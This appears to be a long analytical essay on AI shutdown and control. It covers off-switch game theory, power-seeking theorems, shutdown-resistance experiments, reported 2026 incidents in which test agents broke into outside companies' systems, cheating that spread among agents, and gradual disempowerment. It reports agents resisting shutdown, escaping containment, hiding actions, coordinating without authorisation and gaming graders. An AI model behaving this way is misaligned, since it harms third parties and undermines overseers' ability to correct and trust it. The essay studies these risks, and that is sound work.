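The first term is large when the machine is unsure and the person's decisions depend closely on how good the action is. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. Someone who pressed the switch at random would give the machine no information, so waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

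A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. The same paper gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the child should not be able to switch the car off. But a machine that is wrongly certain of its goal would also ignore any adult who tried to switch it off.

Later papers keep the main result but drop some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any machine belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the person communicate a preference from which the machine estimates *U*. If the person is imperfectly rational, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty is not enough by itself, as the example above shows when *e* is more than a third.

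If developers make a machine less sure than the evidence warrants, it becomes less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose between. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to prefer confident systems. In the model, the machine can also learn about *U* only from the person. If it had another source, it might do best to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

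The game's biggest limitation is that its machine already has the goal of doing what is best for the person. If the person tried to switch off a machine with a different goal, the machine would learn only that the person disapproved, which would give it no reason to stop. The game therefore shows how a machine with the right goal can be safe to correct, and why overconfidence would remove that safety, but not how to give a machine that goal.

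### The 2019 debate about fetching coffee

In "Don't Fear the Terminator," published on Scientific American's website in September 2019, LeCun and Zador argue that people tend to associate intelligence with the wish to dominate because of how humans evolved. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals dominate others and so have more offspring. LeCun and Zador point to intelligent animals that don't seek dominance, such as orangutans, which are mostly solitary, and female elephants, which live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. They argue that AI systems have not been through natural selection, so they don't need a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

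LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed among several well-known researchers. Russell replied with a deliberately simple example in which a machine is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person nearby might switch it off first, and the machine has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the person's chance of intervening is *q*, leaving the person alone is worth 1 − *q* and pressing the button is worth 1. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button for any *q* above zero. Russell stressed that nobody had given this machine emotions, a lust for power or a survival instinct.

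The coffee example is a good answer to LeCun and Zador's article, which argued that intelligence supplies only the means and people supply the goals. Bostrom and Russell agree, and the example depends on this premise, because a system that will serve any goal will also serve a badly chosen one. Even without a survival instinct, a machine told to fetch coffee can have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

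LeCun answered that he understood the point but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would give it a stupid objective and no safeguards. He compared it to warning that cars without brakes would kill people. He added that the coffee machine would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that people could add new terms to its objective whenever it misbehaved. He also said that a second machine built only to stop the first would always win. Zador doubted that killing people would be the best plan anyway, since people would retaliate and an all-powerful robot could instead put a force field around its switch.

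A machine that fetches one coffee has a natural stopping point, but another participant had mentioned a machine that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, and that goal has no stopping point. Zador's force field would be less harmful than killing, but it would still prevent anyone from switching the robot off, and Russell pointed out that this was one of the outcomes he was trying to avoid.

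The most serious reply to the off-switch argument appeals to safeguards. Russell argued that people put wrong objectives into powerful systems all the time, citing Facebook, LeCun's employer, which had maximised clicks before abandoning that objective. LeCun found the example unremarkable because the company had corrected the objective after a bad side effect appeared. The case supports both of them, since it shows that a large company can choose the wrong objective for a system that reaches billions of people, and that it can change the objective afterwards if the system does nothing to prevent it. LeCun thought the remaining disagreement might be over the risk of accidentally building powerful systems whose objectives nobody could modify, which is the risk that the off-switch argument describes.

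Yoshua Bengio tried to summarise the dispute, suggesting that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell would not with human survival at stake. He also worried that, even with good safeguards available, somebody might leave them out through stupidity or greed.

Two of LeCun's points look weaker after the events of 2026. He said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, but companies now sell agents that work alone for hours. He also asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. In the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins of July 2026, people had disabled some guardrails, so competent engineers evidently do leave out some brakes, at least during testing. The companies could still stop the agents, as LeCun would have expected.

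### Do most goals favour staying on?

Russell's example concerns one goal in one invented setting. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how far it generalises. They studied environments in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The agent's goal is represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each state as its reward. An optimal policy is a way of behaving that collects as much reward as possible.

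They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here *R* is a reward function drawn at random, *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit.

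An agent with more options has more power, whatever it wants. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state for ever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

The theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, where "most" is counted over every possible way of shuffling a function's rewards among the states. If an agent can end up permanently in any one of ten states, and one of them is being switched off, then "off" gets the highest reward in only a tenth of the shuffles. In the rest, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward does best to avoid shutdown. Turner and his co-authors also apply the result to the video game *Pac-Man*, where dying leads to a single "game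 over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. For most goals an agent could have in that maze, including goals unrelated to the score, it does better by staying alive.

Like the informal argument, the theorems do not show when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible, and Turner and colleagues expressly make no such claim. They also acknowledge that the results cover only optimal policies in finite models, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal. They add that nobody yet understands formally when an agent that seeks power would take it from others. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar extended the work to goals that an agent learns. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they argued that an agent whose learned goal fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But the same paper notes that Turner himself has argued that trained systems do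 not optimise reward, so results about optimal behaviour may not apply to them.

Thorstad objects to using counts of states to predict what an agent will do. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either developers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland, or a clever agent would see that its states are all much the same, which would mean that counting states was never a good guide to the agent's behaviour. This is a strong objection to treating the fractions of reward functions as probabilities. Turner and colleagues partly concede that developers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards, but they add that it may be hard to find a goal that doesn't reward the wrong kind of power-seeking.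 The objection doesn't affect Russell's coffee example, which doesn't depend on counting.

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests Bostrom's version with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices rationality makes more likely. In a single choice between two options, neither is more likely, because for every set of desires that favours one option, an equally likely set favours the other. Over a series of choices, he finds that Sia leans towards plans that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards options that lead to further choices.

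Sia's tendency to favour options that lead to further choices resembles the result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose that each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With ten prizes and no reason to expect her to prefer any of them, the first has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. But Gallow shows that this is not a desire to survive. Suppose instead that Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so a Sia with random desires is more likely to play. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false", and that its "grains of truth" only weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

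Gallow's results weaken the claim that a superintelligence would probably seek resources and self-improvement whatever it wanted. They do much less to weaken the claim that it might resist correction. An ordinary shutdown, unlike the safe option in the roulette game, prevents Sia from doing anything more, so her leaning towards options that leave her further choices counts against it. Correction also often means changing what a system wants, and Gallow accepts that Sia may be unlikely to let people shut her down for that purpose. Even this is open to dispute, since Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

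Tarsney defends part of the thesis against both critics. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, and proves that random agents tend to prefer more power so defined. But many pairs of options can't be ranked this way. An agent that finds almost every outcome acceptable mainly wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that finds almost every outcome unacceptable wants the power to make a few good ones more likely. We therefore can't always tell which of two positions an agent would prefer without knowing something about its goals.

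The exception is absolute power, or something close to it, because an agent that can bring about nearly any outcome can get what it wants. Tarsney thinks nearly all agents that weigh up outcomes rationally would be tempted by such power, unless they expected to do very well without it or trying to get it would badly set back their goals. In a world of many competing powers, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power, he thinks instrumental convergence may predict little. This makes the theory hard to test, since it predicts least about the fairly weak systems that researchers can safely experiment on.

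Having a reason to avoid correction is also very different from being willing to do anything to avoid it. Thorstad observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every rival. For catastrophe to follow, a system would have to care so little about people that almost any gain in power outweighed harm to them. None of the theorems shows that training will produce such a system. But even a moderate tendency to resist correction could matter a great deal in a system running something important.

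### Do trained models resist shutdown?

In 2019 both sides mostly assumed that designers would write down an objective and the machine would pursue it literally. Russell once imagined a superintelligent machine that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone on Earth tumours to test more treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available. It refused on the grounds that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and prevent suffering. Thorstad argues that language models understand instructions well enough to make such crude misreadings unlikely.

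He is probably right about crude misreadings. But a chatbot's opinion of a hypothetical plan is weak evidence about what an agent will do during a long task. A system can also understand what people want without giving it enough weight. According to Bengio, the agents that escaped containment in 2026 did so to cheat on their assigned tasks.

Shutdown experiments test the argument more directly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses one by Schlatter and colleagues, in which models worked through a series of questions. Partway through, they learned that asking for the next question would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. They concluded that resistance may arise in some leading systems in some situations and may be difficult to eliminate.

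The same paper expresses doubt about how much follows from this. It distinguishes the claim that some present systems resist shutdown from the claim that future systems will resist it even when that would be catastrophic for humanity. The experiment provides direct evidence only about present systems. Most of the results for twelve of the models might even be evidence that resistance is not widespread.

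The models that did resist may have treated shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the questions, as in Russell's coffee example. Or they may have given the original instruction to answer the questions priority over the later warning, without evaluating shutdown at all. That would be a mistake about which instruction mattered more, and clearer instructions might well fix it. Or training may have rewarded them so often for finishing tasks that they learned to get around obstacles of any kind, without working out what shutdown would mean. *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open question whether the most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

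Other laboratory evidence has similar problems. The models that disabled simulated oversight had been told to achieve a goal "at all costs", so their behavior is poor evidence of what they would do without that instruction. The studies of self-preservation that Uuk and colleagues reviewed were too weak to settle the matter.

The break-ins of 2026 happened outside the laboratory, so nobody can dismiss them as artificial. They are good evidence that agents will get past a restriction that blocks a goal. This supports most of the argument, though the break-ins are not evidence that agents resist being switched off.

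A better experiment would vary whether shutdown prevents the task from being completed. Researchers could announce the shutdown before the task is finished in some runs and after it in others, and sometimes tell the model that another copy will complete the work. If models resisted only when shutdown would leave the task undone, that would support Russell's explanation, along with LeCun's remark that the coffee machine is safe once it has delivered the coffee. If they resisted just as much after finishing, they would have acquired something more like the survival instinct that LeCun and Zador said machines would never need.

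## How control could be lost without AGI

None of the models in the shutdown experiments could do most of what people do, but a system may not need to come close to that before people have trouble controlling it. In 2023 Marcus argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that the damage somebody can do depends less on intelligence than on power, which often means access. He pointed out that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He still thought that LLMs had little to do with AGI, but he was worried about "mediocre AI", unreliable systems that companies were connecting to more and more of the world. One start-up had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software.

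Most of his examples involved criminals and terrorists, but he wrote that "the real issue is control", because people had little control over the chatbots of 2023 and later systems might be harder to manage. In an interview that June, he said that fears of extinction could be overblown because the scenarios were not concrete enough (Taipei Times, 2023).

Gary Marcus has grown more alarmed about AI even though he still thinks poorly of the technology. He told Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, that companies selling agents were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". On 10 October 2026, in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) demanded that the US government take such agents off sale until somebody could fix them, as it would a car with defective brakes. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns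 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that he had predicted five days earlier that AI would lead to deaths and that self-regulation would not prevent them. But in September 2026 Marcus wrote that he didn't believe machines were trying to take over the world, or would be any time soon.

These positions are compatible if the harm an AI system can do depends mainly on its access, because a clumsy system with access to the whole internet can do more harm than a clever one without it. But some of the agents that alarmed him in 2026 were also very good at breaking into computers.

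### Agents with a narrow goal and wide access

Suppose a company gives an agent a task with a measurable result, such as passing a test, and the agent gets stuck. It looks for other ways to get the result, and some of these involve systems it wasn't meant to use. If one of them works, the agent has more access and can try more things. People may not notice for days, because agents act much faster than anyone reads their logs. The agent doesn't need a goal of its own or any ability outside computing for this to happen.

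OpenAI's agents took roughly this course in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal software service, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Some also found ways onto the internet and shared them. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the notes. Cybersecurity tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

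The test they were taking, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board are reported to have taken part in the break-in.

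Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. But some had read online that the grader also checked how an agent reached its answer, so the attack on Hugging Face continued for days after it had stopped being useful. OpenAI's own version of the grader did not check this, and the entire intrusion did not raise the agents' scores.

The agents often identified in their written reasoning what was wrong with what they were doing. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

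OpenAI could have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face at any time, but for more than a week nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that the intruder was its own agents.

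Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the test instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. The models were told to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network, and they treated the real companies they came across as part of the exercise. The earliest cases dated from April. When Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in late July, neither had noticed the intrusions.

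Three models were involved, and each behaved differently as evidence grew that its targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it was in a real company's systems, and never stopped for that reason.
- Mythos 5 released harmful software that 15 real computers ran. It had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
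- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Meta confirmed its own case in August (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, also run by Irregular, and had changed another company's internal systems, according to Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. The Batch reports that Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems after a similar mistake in a test by Irregular, but that Google says they stopped each time before finishing. It also describes several smaller episodes outside cybersecurity tests. One OpenAI agent spent somebody else's test cryptocurrency to finish a task and did not report it. Anthropic's Claude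 Haiku 4.5, which was supposed to practise on randomly chosen webpages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

The companies drew different conclusions. OpenAI accepted that its models had been misaligned and named four patterns: cheating on tasks, refusing to give up on impossible ones, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from one another. It called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote that models were approaching capabilities that could allow a "real loss of control". Anthropic saw no sign that a model had pursued its own goal, and judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure", where the harness is the software through which a model acts, than to a failure of alignment. Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular.

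Anthropic's verdict is reasonable for a model that has good reason to think nothing around it is real. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after it had worked out that its surroundings were real. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it should have.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which sounds reassuringly rare. At that rate, though, a million runs would produce more than 40 intrusions. Numbers also make escape likelier when agents work at the same time. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way past a restriction, the chance that at least one succeeds is

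$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 0.70.$$

(The one in a thousand is invented.) If the agents can also leave each other notes, one success is enough for all of them.

### Many systems that nobody steers

People might also lose control through the interaction of many AI systems, even if each is fairly harmless alone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2019 passage in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would make people much better at getting "what we can measure". Suppose a health service uses AI to cut waiting times. The systems learn that adding patients to the list later works as well as treating them sooner, so the recorded times fall while people wait as long as before. If schools, police forces and banks use similar systems, and officials rely on the same figures to check for problems, nobody may notice for years. Christiano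 thought this could become a slow catastrophe. He added that training may produce patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, and that these could come to dominate a system and make it break down suddenly.

In 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described how competition between companies could lead to a loss of control. A company automates its management because machines decide faster. It then prefers to deal with other automated companies, because waiting for a person to sign a contract slows it down. Suppliers that keep people in charge lose business, and either automate or close. Eventually the automated companies trade mainly with one another, in what Critch and Russell call a "production web". They no longer need people as workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to avoid harming them, for instance by using up resources that people need. Any one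 company could still switch its systems off, but it would go bankrupt and the others would carry on.

A complete production web would need machines that can run whole firms, which is close to AGI. But the same mechanism can operate on a smaller scale with very simple programs. In the stock market crash of May 2010, trading programs that each did what their owners wanted drove prices down together. The exchange could stop the fall with a five-second pause because all the trading went through it, but no one has a comparable way to pause an economy.

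There is now some experimental evidence about how behaviour spreads among agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure should capture. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail, and instructions that forbade tricks for passing it. The agent could submit correct code that failed, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected. Agents in teams could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, in which an automatic checker had labelled any code that passed as "accepted".

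Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The gap probably overstates the effect of the example, since teams in which nobody had yet cheated may have had problems that were harder to cheat on. Vaid also ran a fairer test by fixing the contents of the file in advance. Going from no accepted cheat to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Luna's starting rate was so high largely because one sentence in the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

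Vaid then put agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds, and 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the second problem all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

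Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the reviewed cheat also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the file did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the checker had already accepted it.

The experiments involved only programming exercises, where cheating is harmless, and the first cheat was usually planted. Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because they treat it as permission, in which case better labels would help, or because it shows them how to do something they could not work out alone. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so copying is not inevitable in language models, and training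 may well prevent it. But Vaid has shown that testing agents one at a time can badly mislead a developer about how they will behave together. In the Hugging Face break-in, one agent's "GO" overrode another's objection, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without any AI system escaping or misbehaving. They give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well. The first is that people steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second, which matters more, is that the institutions need people to function. This is easy to overlook because it has been true of every society so far.

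A state needs workers to tax and soldiers to fight, so it has reasons to educate them and keep them fairly content. Even a dictator's police can refuse to fire on a crowd. Companies need customers, who mostly earn their money by working. Labour's share of US output has stayed around 60% for over a century. An ideology also needs living people to pass it on, so one that ruins its followers tends to die out with them.

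AI could weaken each of these links. Some states already depend less on their citizens because they live on oil revenue, and Kulveit and colleagues note that such states tend to be less accountable to the public. To see how AI could have a similar effect, suppose a government raises 100 billion a year, 80 billion from taxes on wages and 20 billion from taxes on profits. If it neglects its schools and wages fall by a quarter, it loses 20 billion. Once AI does most of the work, wage taxes might raise 10 billion and profit taxes 90 billion, and the same fall in wages would cost the government only 2.5 billion.

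The natural reply is that one institution can correct another. A government can tax AI companies and pay everybody an income, or regulate AI-made propaganda. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the influence runs in every direction, including harmful ones:

- Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so weaken the laws and attitudes that would have restrained them.
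- A government that pays everybody's income gains power over its citizens at the moment it stops needing their taxes. The payments solve an economic problem by creating a political one.
- A government that decides what AI may publish, in order to protect culture, also gains influence over what voters believe, and can use it to avoid correction.
- People who depend on AI for news and company may oppose limits on it, which makes both companies and politicians less willing to impose them.

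Each change makes the next a little easier, and competition discourages anyone from stopping. A firm that requires human approval for every decision is slower than its rivals, and a country that makes all its firms do so grows more slowly than its neighbours. People could end up living comfortably but with little influence or, in the worst case, unable to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses will pay more for them. Aligning each system with its owner would not prevent this, because every system could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

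The early stages of the process may look good. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete, so a decade of rising pay would not prove that workers were safe. Employment and growth figures show little sign of the process so far, which could mean either that the argument is wrong or that the process is still at an early stage.

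It is debatable how far this counts as losing control *without* AGI, because the full argument requires machines that compete with people in almost every role, which is AGI on most definitions. The argument does not require a sudden leap or a machine much cleverer than people, and a single ministry or industry could lose control of its own affairs long before machines can compete that broadly. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 can therefore take the argument seriously, but should expect the worst loss of control to come late.

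*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption is weak because building advanced chips takes stable governments and long supply chains, which a society might not maintain if it were failing its people badly enough to cause unrest. Another difficulty is that somebody will own the AI companies, so the likelier outcome may be that a few people have a great deal of power and most have none. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners will face the same pressure to hand over decisions as everybody else. That is plausible for a small shareholder, but a founder with a controlling stake can presumably move more slowly than competitors for quite some time.

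### The case that these were failures of engineering

Many people think the incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence that companies were careless than that AI is uncontrollable. The Batch makes this case well. The agents at OpenAI worked together only to pass a test, though they looked like a conspiracy. They exploited flaws that a skilled person could have found. Most of what they did at Hugging Face stemmed from badly set-up tests and poor monitoring, according to Hugging Face's analysis of 17,600 of their actions. The remedies are ordinary ones, such as properly isolated test environments, passwords that expire quickly and give little access, and software that detects suspicious activity. The Batch concludes that developers need better engineering and safety practices rather than a pause in AI development.

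OpenAI's findings support much of this. The company had switched off the protections that its customers' models run under, and it later found that restoring the normal instructions and harness could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. It was also not using its existing software for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests. That software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In Meta's case, Channelwise reports that Irregular described a basic configuration error and denied any sophisticated attack or escape.

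(A cruder version of the argument is that the Hugging Face affair was a marketing stunt. Platformer calls this ridiculous, since OpenAI's models hacked one of its own partners, the company failed to notice for days, and law enforcement became involved.)

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had already set out a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people can remain in control of AI and that its effects will depend on how quickly organisations learn to use it. They still consider it important, and put it in the same class as electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators, insurers and managers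 will want proof that it works.

Like Marcus, they think that a system's power matters more than its intelligence, but they are more hopeful because people decide how much power to give it. Before anybody puts an AI system in charge of something important, it will have to perform reliably at less important jobs, and a system that interprets its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before that. People also have many ways to control a system without approving every step. Engineers have long used audits, limited permissions and automatic cut-outs to manage machines that work faster than they do.

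Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between better AI methods (such as more capable models), the applications developers build on them, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Each moves at its own speed, so fast progress in the laboratory need not bring equally fast change outside it. They think policy should mainly aim for resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage and recover when something unexpected goes wrong. They prefer this to trying to restrict powerful AI to a few people or organisations.

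The events of 2026 fit the point about resilience quite well. With the help of open-source AI models, Hugging Face detected and contained the intruders before OpenAI knew they were its own. Mythos 5 had misused a public software registry, which automatically removed the harmful software after about an hour. None of the four companies permanently lost control of anything.

The argument's weakest point is its reliance on slow adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers and had earned nobody's trust. They were still being tested, so no regulator or insurer yet had reason to look at them, and OpenAI says it never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. Caution at hospitals and banks offers a lot of protection against gradual disempowerment, which can go no faster than institutions hand over their work, but none against an agent that escapes its developer's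 laboratory.

Engineering failures are not obviously less worrying than failures of AI, since they can make bridges collapse. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, asked in Osmonbekov's article what chance other organisations had of containing these agents if their own developers couldn't. Four of the richest AI companies had similar accidents within months of each other, and at least three of them found out late. People at OpenAI saw warning signs in May, but the tests went ahead in July. Better practice would have helped, but the companies had not adopted it beforehand despite strong reasons to do so.

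A leaky test environment also doesn't explain why agents that had described an intrusion as unauthorised carried on with it. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, said this part of the problem was "not something you can solve overnight", according to NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Companies could close the leaks in a few weeks, and largely have, but making an agent reliably restrain itself when it gets past the next barrier is still a research problem. A sceptic can fairly answer that with enough barriers and good monitoring, society can live with imperfectly restrained agents, as it lives with imperfectly honest employees. How long that remains true depends on whether monitoring improves as fast as the agents do.

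### Whether the agents show that AGI is near

People who doubt that AGI is near could take these incidents as proof that humans can lose control of AI well before AGI arrives, while people who expect AGI soon could take them as a sign that it is almost here. In September 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, some of its leaders and Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke openly of AGI's arrival, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work.

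The July agents attacked another company for days to satisfy a check that did not exist, and they got in each other's way so often that some posted complaints. Mythos 5 took the correct date as evidence that the world was fake. Agents from the same few months wrote research papers that human graders rejected outright. None of these agents was AGI by any definition forecasters use, so at least a temporary failure of control does not require AGI.

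However, the episode weakens one of the doubters' arguments, that agents would go astray on any long task because small errors add up. These agents did stray far from what anybody wanted, but they also kept up a complicated joint operation for more than a week, divided the work among themselves and rebuilt their message board after OpenAI wiped it. That is evidence of progress on long tasks, and it should move AGI forecasts somewhat earlier.

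AI agents' success at breaking into computers should change sceptics' views on near-term AGI less than it might seem. Breaking in has a checkable result, so developers can train agents for it as they train them for mathematics. The better sceptical argument is that AI improves fast where a computer can check the result and slowly elsewhere. Anyone who accepted it would have expected agents that hack very well but have poor judgement. This makes long timelines to AGI less reassuring. If evading barriers, finding passwords and keeping copies of itself running are all checkable skills, AI may acquire much of what it needs to escape control years before it can do work that is harder to check, such as running a school.

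The incidents also complicate Marcus's claim that access matters more than intelligence. The claim fits the cases at Anthropic and Meta, where somebody had left the internet connected, and Anthropic's models used basic techniques to get into the other organisations. At OpenAI, nobody had given the agents access to the internet or Hugging Face, and they got both by being good at hacking. As that narrow ability grows, what a system can reach will depend less on what people choose to connect it to.

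In an essay that Axios quotes, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagines "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. He calls a genuine loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". Such agents would need hardly any of the abilities that separate today's AI from AGI, such as good research judgement or manual dexterity. They would need to open accounts and pay bills, though, and current models are surprisingly bad at this. Mythos 5 compromised a real security company almost by accident, but it had earlier tried several ways to get the money for a phone number and failed each time.

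## Whether a distant AGI is a reason to worry now

Some ways of losing control of AI don't require AGI, so they matter regardless of when it arrives. But the worst outcomes mostly involve systems far more capable than today's, and someone who expects those in 2060 may wonder why anyone should spend money on the problem in 2026. The usual answer is that when to start depends on how long preparation will take as well as on when those systems will arrive.

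### How long the preparation takes

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell compares a distant AGI to a large asteroid that astronomers predict will hit the Earth in 2069. Governments would start work on stopping it at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't know in advance how long the job would take.

If AGI arrives in 2060, and making it controllable takes 30 years of research and lawmaking, that work has to begin by 2030. Someone can therefore be quite sure that AGI is decades away and still think that the work has to begin soon.

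Russell long held roughly this combination of views. In a 2016 article for *Scientific American*, he wrote that there were "probably decades in which to plan" for superintelligent machines, and that making them safe looked feasible but not easy. According to the NZ Herald, he expected them "in my kid's lifetime", meaning the next 70 or 80 years, but said he was probably wrong. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked experts when superintelligence would arrive and treated "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon. In a 2016 reply, Russell and a co-author asked whether people should ignore a catastrophe just because most experts think it is more than 25 years off.

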